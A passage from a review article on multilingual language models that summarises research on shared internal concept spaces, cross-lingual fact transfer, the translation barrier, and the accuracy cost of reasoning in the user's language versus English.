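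Schut and colleagues also changed the models' internal vectors directly. A steering vector is the difference between the internal vectors for two contrasting words, such as "love" and "hate". Adding it to the model's vectors as the model writes pushes the text towards love. When the output was in another language, such as French or Mandarin, steering vectors made from English sentences generally worked better than ones made from sentences in that language. They conclude that the models choose their main words in a space centred on English.

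That conclusion is stronger than the steering results support. These models' training data contains more English than any other language, so English sentences may give a cleaner vector for a topic, whatever language the middle layers use. English also doesn't always have an advantage. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) steered Llama 3 towards positive or negative sentiment in Spanish and Chinese, and English words like "good" and "bad" worked about as well as their Spanish or Chinese equivalents.

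The better evidence from Wu and colleagues comes from models with other training mixes. When Baichuan-2, a model trained mainly on Chinese, processed English text, its middle layers were closer to Chinese. BLOOM, which was trained on a more even mix of languages, showed no clear language in its middle layers, yet its vectors for an English sentence and the Chinese translation were still more alike than those for unrelated sentences. A model can therefore share meaning between languages without relying on English. Wu and colleagues hypothesize that models develop one common space for meaning, which can be read in the dominant training language through the logit lens. Llama models seem to use the same space for computer code, since the word "and" became probable in the middle layers when the model was about to continue a list in Python.

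*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's closed models. The researchers looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that occur with a recognisable concept. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts. They then replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt, and the model gave a suitable synonym in each language. This is direct evidence that the shared features affect the answer, though the researchers had to make the "synonym" features six times as strong as normal.

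The features in Claude 3.5 Haiku's middle layers were largely shared across languages, but those that promote the word for "large" often had stronger links to English output than to French or Chinese. Anthropic's researchers describe English as the default output of a multilingual system, which is close to what Wendler and colleagues proposed. The Anthropic team also found that Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features across languages than a smaller model did, especially between languages with different writing systems.

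How strongly a model's internal representations appear to favour English also depends on the measuring method. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) applies several methods to the same vectors in up to 12 models and 27 languages. One is the logit lens, and another ignores output words and compares each vector with those typical of each language. For Llama 3.1, the logit lens still showed a strong presence of English at a depth where the vector comparison already favoured the language of the question. The methods agreed more closely for Apertus, the most multilingual model tested. Bayazit and colleagues advise against treating any one of these methods as a direct view of a model's inner language.

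Models are not trained to have their middle layers read as words, so logit-lens readings of those layers can be unreliable. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between scripts, uses these readings only for the last ten layers and does not treat them as direct evidence of causation. Because of these limits, *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) pairs the logit lens with patching, in which researchers copy vectors from one run of a model into another and check whether the output changes. Both methods suggested that models default early on to English and other well-resourced languages in Latin script. When the target language was Russian, Cyrillic tokens had at most 10% of the probability up to layer 23, then 38% at layer 24 and 97% at layer 33.

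On balance, this evidence supports shared concepts with a bias towards English over a hidden translation into English. But most of it comes from languages with plenty of text, and a shared space helps a Hausa speaker only if the model can map Hausa questions into it. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) attributes failures outside English to weak features in the middle and late layers, and to tokenizers that force the early layers to use their capacity to reassemble words. If that is right, the explanations based on tokenization and internal representation partly overlap.

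Direct comparisons of African languages have begun only recently. *Geometric Representations of African Languages* (2026) uses 1,628 English sentences and their machine translations to test whether African languages share a regional hub in two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Aya Expanse 32B. It compares them with Danish, Finnish and Quechua, but the researchers cannot show that these languages match the African ones in training resources or translation quality. A difference in either could make the vectors for one group look more alike.

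### Whether a fact learned in one language is available in another

Researchers can also test transfer between languages from a model's answers alone, by asking in one language about facts that the model probably learned only in another. An ordinary translated benchmark cannot test this, because a model that answers correctly in both English and French may have learned the fact separately in each language.

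Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *Crosslingual Capabilities and Knowledge Barriers in Multilingual Large Language Models*, tried to force transfer between languages by mixing them within a question. They translated the question and each of the four options of MMLU items into a language chosen at random from English, French, German, Spanish and Italian. GPT-4 scored 81.8% on the English originals and 68.6% on the mixed versions. The other 14 models also did worse on the mixed versions.

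Much of GPT-4's drop probably came from the strange format. When the prompt included five worked examples mixed in the same way, its score rose to 77.7%, which recovered more than two-thirds of the drop from the original English score. Five examples can hardly supply the knowledge needed for thousands of questions. The models also tended to avoid an option in a different language from the rest. They scored lowest when the correct option was the only one not in English, and higher than on the all-English questions when a wrong option was the only one not in English.

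In a second experiment, Chua and colleagues controlled the source of the knowledge by training models on English texts about Harry Potter, then giving them a multiple-choice quiz in five languages. Accuracy rose in English and remained higher there than in the other languages. Across 16 languages, models without this training were much less accurate in Bengali and Amharic than in French or German. These low scores don't by themselves show that knowledge failed to transfer between languages, because a model may not understand an Amharic question at all.

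In *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) used gaps in Wikipedia instead. They chose articles that existed in only one of 12 languages in July 2023, wrote a question about each, and translated it into the other 11. One article was about Tobias Meister, the actor who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German. A model's training text about Meister is probably mainly in German, so to name him in answer to a Hindi question, the model needs to use what it learned from German text. The set has 384 questions, each in 12 languages, for a total of 4,608.

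Overall success is the share of cases in which a model answers correctly in both the source language and the tested language. The transfer score is the same share, calculated only over facts that the model knew in the source language. Dividing overall success by the transfer score gives the share of all facts that the model knew in the source language.

| Model | Known in source language | Transfer score | Overall success |
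|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 64% | 65.0% | 41.6% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 67.0% | 38.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 60.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 40.3% | 8.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12% | 23.5% | 2.8% |

The three large models failed to transfer at least a third of the facts they knew. The small models' bigger problem was not knowing the fact in any language. Size had a limited effect on transfer. Among seven Qwen 2.5 models, the transfer score rose quickly up to 14 billion parameters, but the largest model, about five times that size, scored only about 7 points higher than the 14-billion-parameter model.

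Facts usually transferred more easily between languages with the same script. Gemini 2.0 Pro transferred every fact it knew from German to Indonesian, an unrelated language in Latin letters, but only 23.5% from Portuguese to Japanese. These figures come from very few questions, since the set has only 16 in German and 23.5% is consistent with 4 correct answers out of 17. Scores also depended on direction, averaging 78.6% for transfer from Hindi and 59.6% for transfer into Hindi.

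The design assumes that Wikipedia is a good guide to a model's training text. A Hindi news site may well have mentioned Meister, in which case a correct answer in Hindi needs no transfer. The questions also cover none of the languages with the widest gaps. Even Hindi, which has the least web text of the 12 languages, has far more than Hausa.

### Teaching a model facts that nobody else knows

Testing models on invented facts avoids the uncertainty about what their training text contained. In *Assessing Cross-lingual Knowledge Conductivity in LLMs*, Lasik, Dušek and Lango (2026) created 400 fictional Poles, each with a year of birth, a year of death and a home city. They trained small models on questions and answers covering all 400 in English and half of them in a second language. They then asked the models about the other half in the second language.

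| Language of the question | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3 1B | Llama 3 3B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 26.6% | 36.1% | 36.0% | 46.8% |
| Italian | 27.9% | 34.1% | 38.5% | 46.1% |
| Polish | 22.9% | 37.1% | 27.5% | 27.9% |
| Chinese | 16.2% | 24.9% | 18.3% | 26.6% |
| Japanese | 7.8% | 23.2% | 12.6% | 14.9% |

No model reached 50% in any language, although the answers were only years and city names. Qwen3's poor result in Chinese is surprising, given Alibaba's focus on that language. The smallest Llama beat the largest in Polish and Japanese, possibly because the researchers trained each model until it had learned the facts and the smallest one needed more training.

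The same models were much more consistent about real people. Of the questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly in English, it also answered about 94% correctly in Japanese, compared with 15% for the invented people. Its training data may have covered many of the real people in both languages, or facts learned from a short course of question-and-answer training may be harder to use in another language than facts learned from many different texts. If the second explanation is right, Lasik and colleagues understate how well ordinary knowledge transfers.

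In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), researchers removed all mentions of certain people, places and other entities from Persian text, then trained a model further on that text. They tested the model in Persian on facts about those entities, which it could have learned only from English. It scored 39.9%, against a floor of 26.0% for a model with no transfer. With the same adjustment as for guessing, this means about 19% of the facts transferred. The result may be more relevant to Urdu than the results for French or Italian because Persian and Urdu have similar scripts.

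### Understanding, finding and expressing

A model has to process the question, retrieve the fact and produce the answer, and it can fail at any of these stages. Researchers can isolate one stage by making the others easy or by changing only that stage.

Goldman and colleagues isolated the search for the fact by giving Gemini 2.0 Flash increasing amounts of help:

| Added to the question | Overall success | Transfer score |
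|---|---|---|
| nothing | 34.5% | 62.3% |
| advice to use knowledge from other languages | 35.3% | 64.4% |
| name of the source language | 41.4% | 70.0% |
| title of the source article | 47.4% | 75.8% |
| the relevant passage, in the source language | 94.3% | 96.0% |

When given the passage, the model could use the German text to answer a Hindi question in Hindi, so its failures without the passage must have come mostly from not retrieving the fact. The increase in overall success with the passage overstates how often retrieval failed, because the passage also supplies facts that the model hadn't learned in any language. Naming the source language raised overall success by 7 points, so in some cases the model had stored the fact but did not retrieve it from the question alone.

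In *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) examined whether models mistranslate words because they fail to understand them or because they fail to express them in the target language. They had two open models, Aya-23-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, translate 400 words from Spanish, Hindi or Telugu into 36 languages, including Swahili, Amharic and Nepali. The instructions were always in English. Using the logit lens, they checked whether a correct translation appeared in any language other than the source before the last layer. If it did, they concluded that the model had understood the word and that any later error was a failure of expression.

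Changing only the source language tests a model's understanding separately from its ability to produce the target language. Averaged over the target languages, a correct translation appeared somewhere in Aya's later layers 84.6% of the time for Spanish words and 25.3% of the time for Telugu words. Aya did badly with Telugu words even when translating them into French. Llama did much better with Telugu, although its developers don't list Telugu as a supported language.

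To measure failures of expression, Bafna and colleagues calculated

(correct before the last layer − correct in the output) / wrong in the output

In an average of 59% of Llama's failures, the right word had appeared in some language in the earlier layers and then been lost. For translation from Spanish into Marathi, the figure was 91%. The researchers conclude that models often solve a task but cannot put the solution into a low-resource language, a problem they call the "translation barrier". English made up only 48.5% of the correct words in Llama's earlier layers and 30.7% in Aya's. Most of the rest were in other high-resource languages.

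These percentages probably overstate the barrier. A word counted as understood if a correct version appeared in any of several layers and any of dozens of languages, whereas the output had to be right in one language on one attempt. The stages also overlap. For Spanish source words, Aya's earlier layers contained the right word 33 percentage points more often when the target was English than when it was Amharic, although the Spanish should have been equally easy to understand in both cases.

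Word translation also depends on expression more than most tasks do. On a multiple-choice test, a model can answer with a single letter without writing any Hausa, so the translation barrier cannot explain much of GPT-4's 61-point gap on school science. Models also did not do noticeably better on NaijaFacts when they could answer Hausa questions in English. When a question has a short factual answer, models more likely struggle to understand the question or find the fact than to express the answer. Expression should matter more when a model gives a long explanation of a medical condition or writes out its reasoning in Hausa before answering.

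| Stage | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the question | source language of a word (Bafna and colleagues) | right word found for 84.6% of Spanish words and 25.3% of Telugu words |
| Finding the fact | passage supplied or withheld (Goldman and colleagues) | transfer score of 96.0% with the passage and 62.3% without |
| Expressing the answer | layer at which they read the answer (Bafna and colleagues) | 59% of Llama's failures came after the right word had appeared |

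### Repairing the connection

If a faulty connection between languages causes errors, strengthening it should raise accuracy without teaching the model any new facts. Steering is the most direct way to test this. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) uses one vector to strengthen the recall of a fact and another to strengthen its translation into the output language, so researchers can compare their effects separately and together. Neither vector is specific to one language. Most other steering experiments, including those by Schut and colleagues and Wu and colleagues, changed the topic or mood of a text. These experiments show that the shared space influences the output, but not that steering corrects wrong answers.

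Training methods have clearer results. Lasik and colleagues used translated sentences and instructions to bring a model's vectors for two languages closer together, then repeated their test with the fictional Poles. Llama 3 3B's scores in Polish and Chinese rose by more than 70%, which in Chinese would mean an increase from 18% to about 31%. Bielik, a Polish model with 4.5 billion parameters, more than doubled its score on facts taught in Polish and asked about in Czech. The method did not help the 1B Llama model on this test, and it did not consistently improve either Llama model on other language tests.

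Extra training on text in the target language also improved transfer for Polish and Japanese. A version of Llama 3 8B with extra training on Polish scored 42.4% on the invented facts in Polish, up from 27.9%, but its accuracy on real people in English fell from 52.3% to 43.8%. Extra Japanese text raised the Japanese score by 4 points, and extra Chinese text made no real difference.

Chua and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on Wikipedia articles in which the language changed every few words. Its score on the mixed-language MMLU questions rose from 48.6% to 50.9%, while its English score stayed at about 60%, which closed roughly a fifth of the gap. Training that mixed only five European languages also improved results on the Harry Potter quiz in languages outside the mix, including Bengali and Amharic, so the benefit did not come only from extra practice in the language being tested.

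*PolyFact* (2026) compares several training methods on identical facts in 12 languages, including Swahili and Bengali. The researchers therefore reason that any difference between languages must come from access to the knowledge rather than the knowledge itself. This assumes that a model stores each fact once for all languages. If it learned a fact separately in English and in French but never in Swahili, a low Swahili score could reflect missing training text as well as poor access.

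### What remains hidden in closed models

The logit lens and steering need access to a model's parameters, so outside researchers cannot use them on Claude, GPT or Gemini. Anthropic's work on Claude 3.5 Haiku is a rare study of a closed model's internal representations, but it covers an older model, simple prompts and three high-resource languages. Its method also misses part of how the model moves information between tokens. The study does not show whether a Hausa question would activate the same features as an English one.

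Outsiders can still run behavioural tests, but the results are harder to interpret. The closed models in *ECLeKTic* date from 2024 and early 2025. If their successors score higher, the reason could be that they transfer facts better or that their developers added translated articles to the training text. Teaching a model invented facts would distinguish between these explanations, but Lasik and colleagues had the resources to do so only with models of up to 8 billion parameters.

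The best indication for low-resource languages in late 2026 is the small gap that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 showed on the British and American questions in NaijaFacts. Very little Hausa text can contain those statistics, so the models must have drawn mainly on English or other high-resource text. Qwen3 did far worse. Alibaba has published the parameters of most Qwen3 models, so outside researchers could find out whether the models fail to understand the Hausa question or fail to retrieve the figure. Only Anthropic and OpenAI can examine the internal representations behind their own models' success.

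## How the language of the model's written reasoning matters

Users cannot see a model's internal representations, but many current models also reason in plain text, writing out intermediate steps before they answer, sometimes thousands of words long. Developers call models trained to do this at length reasoning models. The language of the steps, called the reasoning language, can differ from the language of the question. A model may translate a Swahili problem into English, solve it in English and reply in Swahili. Its accuracy then depends on how well it reads Swahili and how well it reasons in English, and a user who reads only Swahili cannot check the steps.

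### School mathematics in 2022

In *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners*, Shi, Suzgun and colleagues (2022) ran an early comparison of the languages in which models reason. They created the Multilingual Grade School Math (MGSM) test by paying professional translators to put 250 English school mathematics problems, each needing two to eight steps, into ten languages, including German, Chinese, Swahili and Telugu. The translators agreed in writing not to use machine translation.

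The researchers tested GPT-3 and PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. Up to six worked examples in the prompt showed the model whether to answer directly, write steps in the language of the question or write them in English. These are the average scores over the ten languages:

| Format of the answer | GPT-3 | PaLM |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 11.3% | 18.3% |
| Steps in the question's language | 23.7% | 46.7% |
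| Steps in English | 29.2% | 50.1% |

Having the model write out its reasoning steps improved accuracy far more than switching those steps from the question's language to English. The switch helped PaLM most on Japanese questions (from 40.0% to 49.6%) and Swahili questions (from 35.2% to 44.4%), but slightly lowered its accuracy on Thai and Chinese ones. PaLM's average with English steps dropped to 32.0% when the questions in the worked examples were also in English.

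### How often models switch language

Prompts for today's reasoning models usually contain no worked examples, and many of these models reason in English or Chinese by default. In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six open models on MGSM and two harder sets, AIME (an American mathematics competition) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). Every prompt specified which language the model should reason in. The table shows the AIME results for one of the models, the 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's Distilled-R1, when the question and the requested reasoning were in the same language.

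| Language | Reasoning in that language | Most common other language |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 99.8% | – |
| Bengali | 98.3% | English, 1.7% |
| Telugu | 96.7% | English, 3.3% |
| German | 96.4% | English, 1.7% |
| Thai | 41.7% | Chinese, 35.7% |
| Swahili | 25.0% | English, 75.0% |
| Japanese | 8.8% | Chinese, 80.2% |
| French | 3.3% | English, 96.7% |

Neither the amount of training text nor the script explains this order. French has far more training text than Telugu, and both Telugu and Japanese use non-Latin scripts.

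The paper's headline compliance rate for this model is lower, at 46%, because it averages over all 121 combinations of question language and requested language, including French questions with an instruction to think in Telugu. When the two languages matched, the model complied more than 60% of the time. It also switched languages more often on harder problems. On the easier problems in MGSM, it complied 94% of the time over all combinations.

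Training a model to reason in the language of the prompt can be hard. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (Jinnai, 2026) found that only 33% to 43% of Qwen3-8B's reasoning traces on Japanese mathematics, coding and science tasks contained any Japanese, even counting traces with a single hiragana character. After 15,000 steps of training with a reward for reasoning in Japanese, only 6 of 192 sampled traces contained any. A version of the model with extra pre-training on Japanese text switched completely to reasoning in Japanese within a few hundred steps.

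### Why a test has to control the reasoning language

Suppose a model scores 90% on English questions, reasoning in English. On the Urdu versions it scores 84% when it reasons in English and 76% when it reasons in Urdu. If it reasons in Urdu on a fraction q of the Urdu questions, and the choice doesn't depend on the question, the measured gap is

90 − [84 × (1 − q) + 76 × q] = 6 + 8q

points. The gap is 6 points if the model always reasons in English and 14 if it always reasons in Urdu. Two models that read Urdu equally well could therefore have very different gaps, and an update that only made a model switch to English more often would look like progress in Urdu. A test that leaves the reasoning language uncontrolled can't attribute the gap to the prompt language. The developers of *UrduMMLU* excluded one model's result for a related reason, since its reasoning mode was on for only one of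 the two runs.

Discarding answers to Urdu questions when the model reasoned in the wrong language can bias the results. If models switch languages more often on hard questions, the remaining questions will be skewed toward easier ones. A sounder test sets the reasoning language in the instructions, checks it with a language-detection program, and reports accuracy on Urdu questions separately for Urdu and English reasoning.

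### What it costs to reason in the user's language

Qi and colleagues also forced the models to comply, by starting the reasoning with a sentence in the requested language that announced the model would think in it. Compliance rose above 80% for every model on every test, and to 98% for the 32-billion-parameter Distilled-R1 on AIME. Accuracy usually fell:

| Model | AIME | GPQA | MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
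| Distilled-R1 1.5B | 4.8% → 2.7% | 10.5% → 6.9% | 28.6% → 21.8% |
| Distilled-R1 7B | 17.4% → 8.3% | 25.5% → 19.2% | 50.5% → 48.9% |
| Distilled-R1 14B | 27.2% → 14.4% | 40.5% → 29.1% | 68.1% → 63.9% |
| Distilled-R1 32B | 25.5% → 17.0% | 40.3% → 33.4% | 70.2% → 71.7% |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 31.2% → 17.2% | 26.6% → 23.4% | 57.3% → 51.7% |
| Skywork-OR1 32B | 44.8% → 29.6% | 53.6% → 39.8% | 75.4% → 71.9% |

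The table only partly supports the researchers' conclusion that the loss shrinks as models grow. On GPQA, the larger Skywork model lost 14 points, while the smaller one lost 3. These averages also seem to cover all 121 combinations, so they don't isolate the loss for a Thai speaker who wants Thai reasoning about a Thai question.

Further training on 100 translated solutions raised the 7-billion-parameter Distilled-R1's compliance with the requested reasoning language to nearly 100% in Thai and Telugu and about 80% in Japanese, but its accuracy still fell. Using 250 solutions barely helped. The loss can be smaller on other tasks. In *MET* (2026), a study of moral reasoning, forcing Qwen3-4B to reason in the user's language lowered its average score by 2.17 points.

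A model will probably do badly when forced to reason in any language it has had little practice reasoning in. In *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026) therefore gave models equal practice in the reasoning languages they compared. For each of five languages, they trained two versions of Qwen3-8B on the same questions and answers in that language, using about 10 billion tokens per version. One version learned from reasoning in that language and the other from reasoning in English. The table shows accuracy averaged over five sets of tests, and on AIME alone.

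| Language | Average: own language | Average: English | AIME: own language | AIME: English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 72.4% | 75.0% | 55.7% | 62.8% |
| German | 72.6% | 75.7% | 54.6% | 62.1% |
| Spanish | 72.4% | 74.3% | 56.1% | 61.3% |
| Chinese | 70.8% | 73.9% | 53.9% | 59.1% |
| Swahili | 67.0% | 70.5% | 47.7% | 59.7% |

Reasoning in a language other than English lowers accuracy by 1.9 to 3.5 points on average. Most of the drop comes from the competition problems, where reasoning in Swahili lowered accuracy by 12 points. On a corrected version of MGSM, however, the model that reasoned in Swahili scored higher than its English-reasoning counterpart (93.2% against 89.7%).

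Even these figures may overstate how much accuracy is lost when a model reasons in a language other than English. Gemma-3-27B produced the non-English reasoning by translating in chunks of about 2,000 tokens, which made it less coherent. Qwen3-8B's pre-training data also contained far more English than Swahili.

The researchers recovered some of the loss by copying middle layers from a version trained entirely in English into the versions that reasoned in other languages. This worked without further training, which fits the evidence that middle layers largely share concepts across languages. It closed 60% of the average gap in Swahili and more than 80% in French and German, but on AIME it recovered only about half the loss in French and less than a quarter in Swahili.

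Jinnai's Japanese-reasoning model scored 86.7% on a test of everyday morality in Japan, slightly below the 88.3% of the model it was built from, which usually reasons in English. It also did worse on a translated test built from the moral judgements of English speakers. Jinnai suspects that training mainly on mathematics and code had weakened the model's social judgement in general, so these scores are weak evidence about the effect of the reasoning language.

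### Misreading the question

If a model reasons in English regardless of the prompt's language, poor reasoning in Swahili can't explain its errors on Swahili questions. Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, tested whether such models misread the question instead. The five main models they tested wrote most of their reasoning in English for questions in ten languages. They placed the original English version of each question at the start of the model's reasoning and measured how much accuracy rose. The results below are for the easiest of three levels of mathematics problems, with 125 problems per language.

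| Model | English | Swahili | Swahili, English version supplied | Telugu | Telugu, English version supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.1% | 7.2% | 67.7% | 41.1% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 96.5% | 29.3% | 88.0% | 69.9% | 87.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.3% | 61.3% | 93.3% | 76.8% | 93.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 95.2% | 73.3% | 92.0% | 82.1% | 94.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 96.0% | 78.7% | 88.8% | 81.1% | 89.6% |

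Among the Qwen models, the gap between English and Swahili shrinks from 83 points to 22 as model size increases, and most of the remaining gap disappears once the English version is available. This also holds at the highest difficulty level, where Qwen3-4B scored 53.9% in English and 28.8% in Swahili. With the English version, its Swahili score rose to 50.4%.

Kang and colleagues then divided each gap into parts. Let S₀ be the normal accuracy, S_U the accuracy with the English question supplied, S_T the accuracy when they read the answer from the reasoning instead of the final reply, and S_UT the accuracy with both changes. The part due to understanding is

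½ × [(S_U − S₀) + (S_UT − S_T)]

which averages the effect of supplying the English question with and without the other change. For Qwen3-4B in Swahili this is ½ × [(88.0 − 29.3) + (90.1 − 31.7)], or 58.6 of the 67.2 points. The corresponding formula assigns 2.3 points to writing the final reply. Kang and colleagues attribute the remaining 6.4 points to reasoning.

The gap that remains can have causes other than reasoning failure. Qwen3-4B scored 88.0% in German, and supplying the English question raised this only to 89.6%, so nearly four-fifths of the German gap counts as a reasoning failure. But the model was again reasoning mostly in English about the same problems, so faulty questions or errors in reading the model's answers are more plausible causes. Peter and colleagues found both in MGSM, which overlaps with this problem set.

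Supplying the original English also bypasses any mistake in the Swahili translation, so the method may attribute a translator's error to the model. But gpt-oss-20b solved 78.7% of the same Swahili problems, so at most about a fifth of them can be unusable, which is far too few to explain Qwen3-4B's gap.

The matched training by Lasbordes and colleagues supports the emphasis on understanding. Their model trained entirely in English averaged 38.0% on the Swahili tests. Training on Swahili questions and answers with English reasoning raised the average by 32.5 points, to 70.5%. The choice between Swahili and English reasoning made a difference of only 3.5 points.

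### Direct and step-by-step answers in Urdu

UrduBench tests how open models of up to 14 billion parameters solve problems in Urdu. Shafique and colleagues built it by translating four English tests, including MGSM and MATH-500, a set of 500 harder mathematics problems. IndicTrans2, NLLB, Qwen-3-30B and Gemini-2.5-Pro each produced a translation, GPT-5.1 produced another version, and a program flagged missing options and leftover English. Native speakers then made the final selection. When they chose one of the four original translations over GPT-5.1's version, they chose Gemini's 85% of the time, so the benchmark depends heavily on one system.

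On MGSM, the researchers asked each model either for the final number alone or for a step-by-step solution, with the instructions in Urdu.

| Model | Answer only | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 80.4% | 80.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 54.8% | 64.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill (14B) | 54.4% | 59.2% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 38.4% | 32.4% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 8.0% | 33.6% |
| Rnj-1 | 22.4% | 13.2% |

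The paper reports substantial gains from step-by-step prompts in nearly all models, but 8 of the 23 models did worse with them. The median change was a gain of 2 points, or five problems, which is smaller than the margin of error for most individual models. Writing out steps helped PaLM far more in 2022. Newer models may write out steps even when asked for only a number, so the two prompts may differ less than they appear to.

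MATH-500 sorts its problems into five levels of difficulty. All the results below are for step-by-step prompts in Urdu.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 86.1% | 83.3% | 80.0% | 69.5% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill (14B) | 79.1% | 70.0% | 76.2% | 65.6% | 63.4% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 76.7% | 67.8% | 66.7% | 69.5% | 56.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.7% | 56.7% | 46.7% | 32.8% | 23.1% |
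| Gemma2-9B | 74.4% | 56.7% | 44.8% | 29.7% | 12.7% |

The two reasoning models in the table, DeepSeek's and Phi-4, lose much less accuracy on hard problems than the other models. Shafique and colleagues suggest that working in Urdu amplifies the difficulty of the mathematics, but their results can't show this without English scores for comparison, because accuracy also falls on hard problems in English.

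All four reasoning models scored higher on the Urdu version of MATH-500 than on the Urdu version of MGSM, which is much easier. Phi-4-mini-reasoning, for example, scored 65.8% on MATH-500 and 32.4% on MGSM. MGSM problems are short stories in Urdu, whereas the translators left every formula in MATH-500 unchanged. A model that reads Urdu badly but calculates well would show this pattern, so the results fit the explanation that the models misread the questions.

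Shafique and colleagues also call consistent use of Urdu a prerequisite for good reasoning, but their evidence is weak. Across the eight models with both figures, the correlation between accuracy and the share of answers entirely in Urdu is only 0.16. Falcon-h1-7B was the third most accurate, although it was among the least consistent, at 89.2%. The check also covers the final answers, so it doesn't show which language a model reasoned in.

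### Whether the cost persists in the newest models

*DeepSEA* (Han, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tested models, including some released this year, in 12 Southeast Asian languages. The tests include MGSM and a set of school science questions from Indonesia, with professional translations. For the scores below, each model had to write its reasoning steps in the language of the question. The low-resource group has eight languages, including Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Javanese.

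| Model | Mathematics: English | Mathematics: low-resource | Science: English | Science: low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 99.2% | 96.4% | 86.5% | 86.1% |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 98.8% | 95.4% | 84.9% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 96.4% | 92.8% | 85.3% | 83.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 96.0% | 83.6% | 79.2% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.2% | 36.2% | 68.2% | 49.2% |

A model that reasons in English about Lao questions is unlikely to score higher than it does when everything is in English. The gaps in the table are therefore a rough upper limit on how much accuracy a model loses by reasoning in the user's language. For the three proprietary models, the limit is 2.8 to 3.6 points in mathematics and 0.4 to 2.3 points in science. For Qwen2.5-7B, it is 57 points in mathematics and 19 in science.

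Han and colleagues also directly compared reasoning in English with reasoning in the question's language, and found that models did better in English, especially on questions in low-resource languages. But when they asked for native-language reasoning, they also translated the rest of the prompt, so the language of the instructions may explain part of the difference.

The loss of accuracy therefore appears small in the strongest models, at least on school-level problems. It may be larger on competition mathematics, where Lasbordes and colleagues found most of the loss and which *DeepSEA* doesn't include. The instructions also apply only to the steps in the reply. A proprietary model may reason beforehand in text that the user never sees in full, and that reasoning could still be in English.

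### Accuracy against readability

One of the Swahili problems in Kang and colleagues' study involves oranges, one of which is bad. Qwen3-4B wrote in English that the question was confusing, ignored the bad orange and gave a wrong answer. That remark would have warned a user who read English, but one who knew only Swahili would have seen a page of text they couldn't read, followed by an ordinary Swahili answer.

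The reasoning does not always contain such warnings. Kang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to judge from the English reasoning whether the model had understood the question. It scored 71.7% for Qwen3-4B but only 51.9% for gpt-oss-20b, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. If people did no better, translating gpt-oss-20b's reasoning into Swahili would not have helped them detect a misread question. Readable steps can also be useless. For example, 85% of the Japanese traces from Jinnai's model began with a question about whether the model was permitted to solve the problem.

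Qi and colleagues argue that users need reasoning they can read in order to oversee a model, but they did not test whether readable reasoning helps people catch more errors, or whether the written steps produced the answer. The benefit of native-language reasoning is therefore less well measured than the loss of accuracy.

On school mathematics, a strong model is almost as accurate when it reasons in the user's language as when it reasons in English, so a teacher who wants pupils to follow the working has good reason to ask for it in their language. The choice is harder for difficult problems, where users most need to check the steps and English reasoning has its largest advantage. Reasoning in English and then explaining the solution in Swahili, for example, would keep that advantage. The user could check the explanation for mistakes, but it might leave out the step where the model misread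 the question.

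## Choosing between the user's language, English and translation

Translating a question into English first can help when a model misreads a language such as Hausa but does well in English. In 2023 this was good advice for most low-resource languages, and it can still make a large difference for weaker models. The strongest models of late 2026 have much less to gain, because they answer almost as accurately in Swahili or Yoruba as in English, and translation can introduce errors.

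### Five ways to ask

| Procedure | What it needs | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Ask wholly in the user's language | a model that reads and writes the language well, and instructions from a fluent writer | answers to a slightly different question, or replies in the wrong language |
| English instructions, native content | a developer who controls the instructions and names the reply language | replies in English, or in a mixture |
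| Translate everything first | a separate translation system, usually in both directions | a sensible answer to a question nobody asked |
| Let the model translate for itself | a model that already reads the language, and a second step | the same misreading as before, now visible in English |
| Translate selected parts | tests of which parts to translate for each task | names or phrases that no longer match between the parts |

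The third and fourth procedures are both forms of translate-then-ask. A user can try the first, third or fourth in an ordinary chat window, but the other two mostly concern developers, who write instructions that the user never sees.

The first two options differ only in the instruction language, which made little difference to strong models in most of the tests described earlier. However, *M-GATE* reports that its marking program could not read as many of the replies when the instructions were in the language being tested but the answer had to be an English "Yes" or "No". A developer whose software has to read the reply may therefore want English instructions even if they don't improve the model's accuracy.

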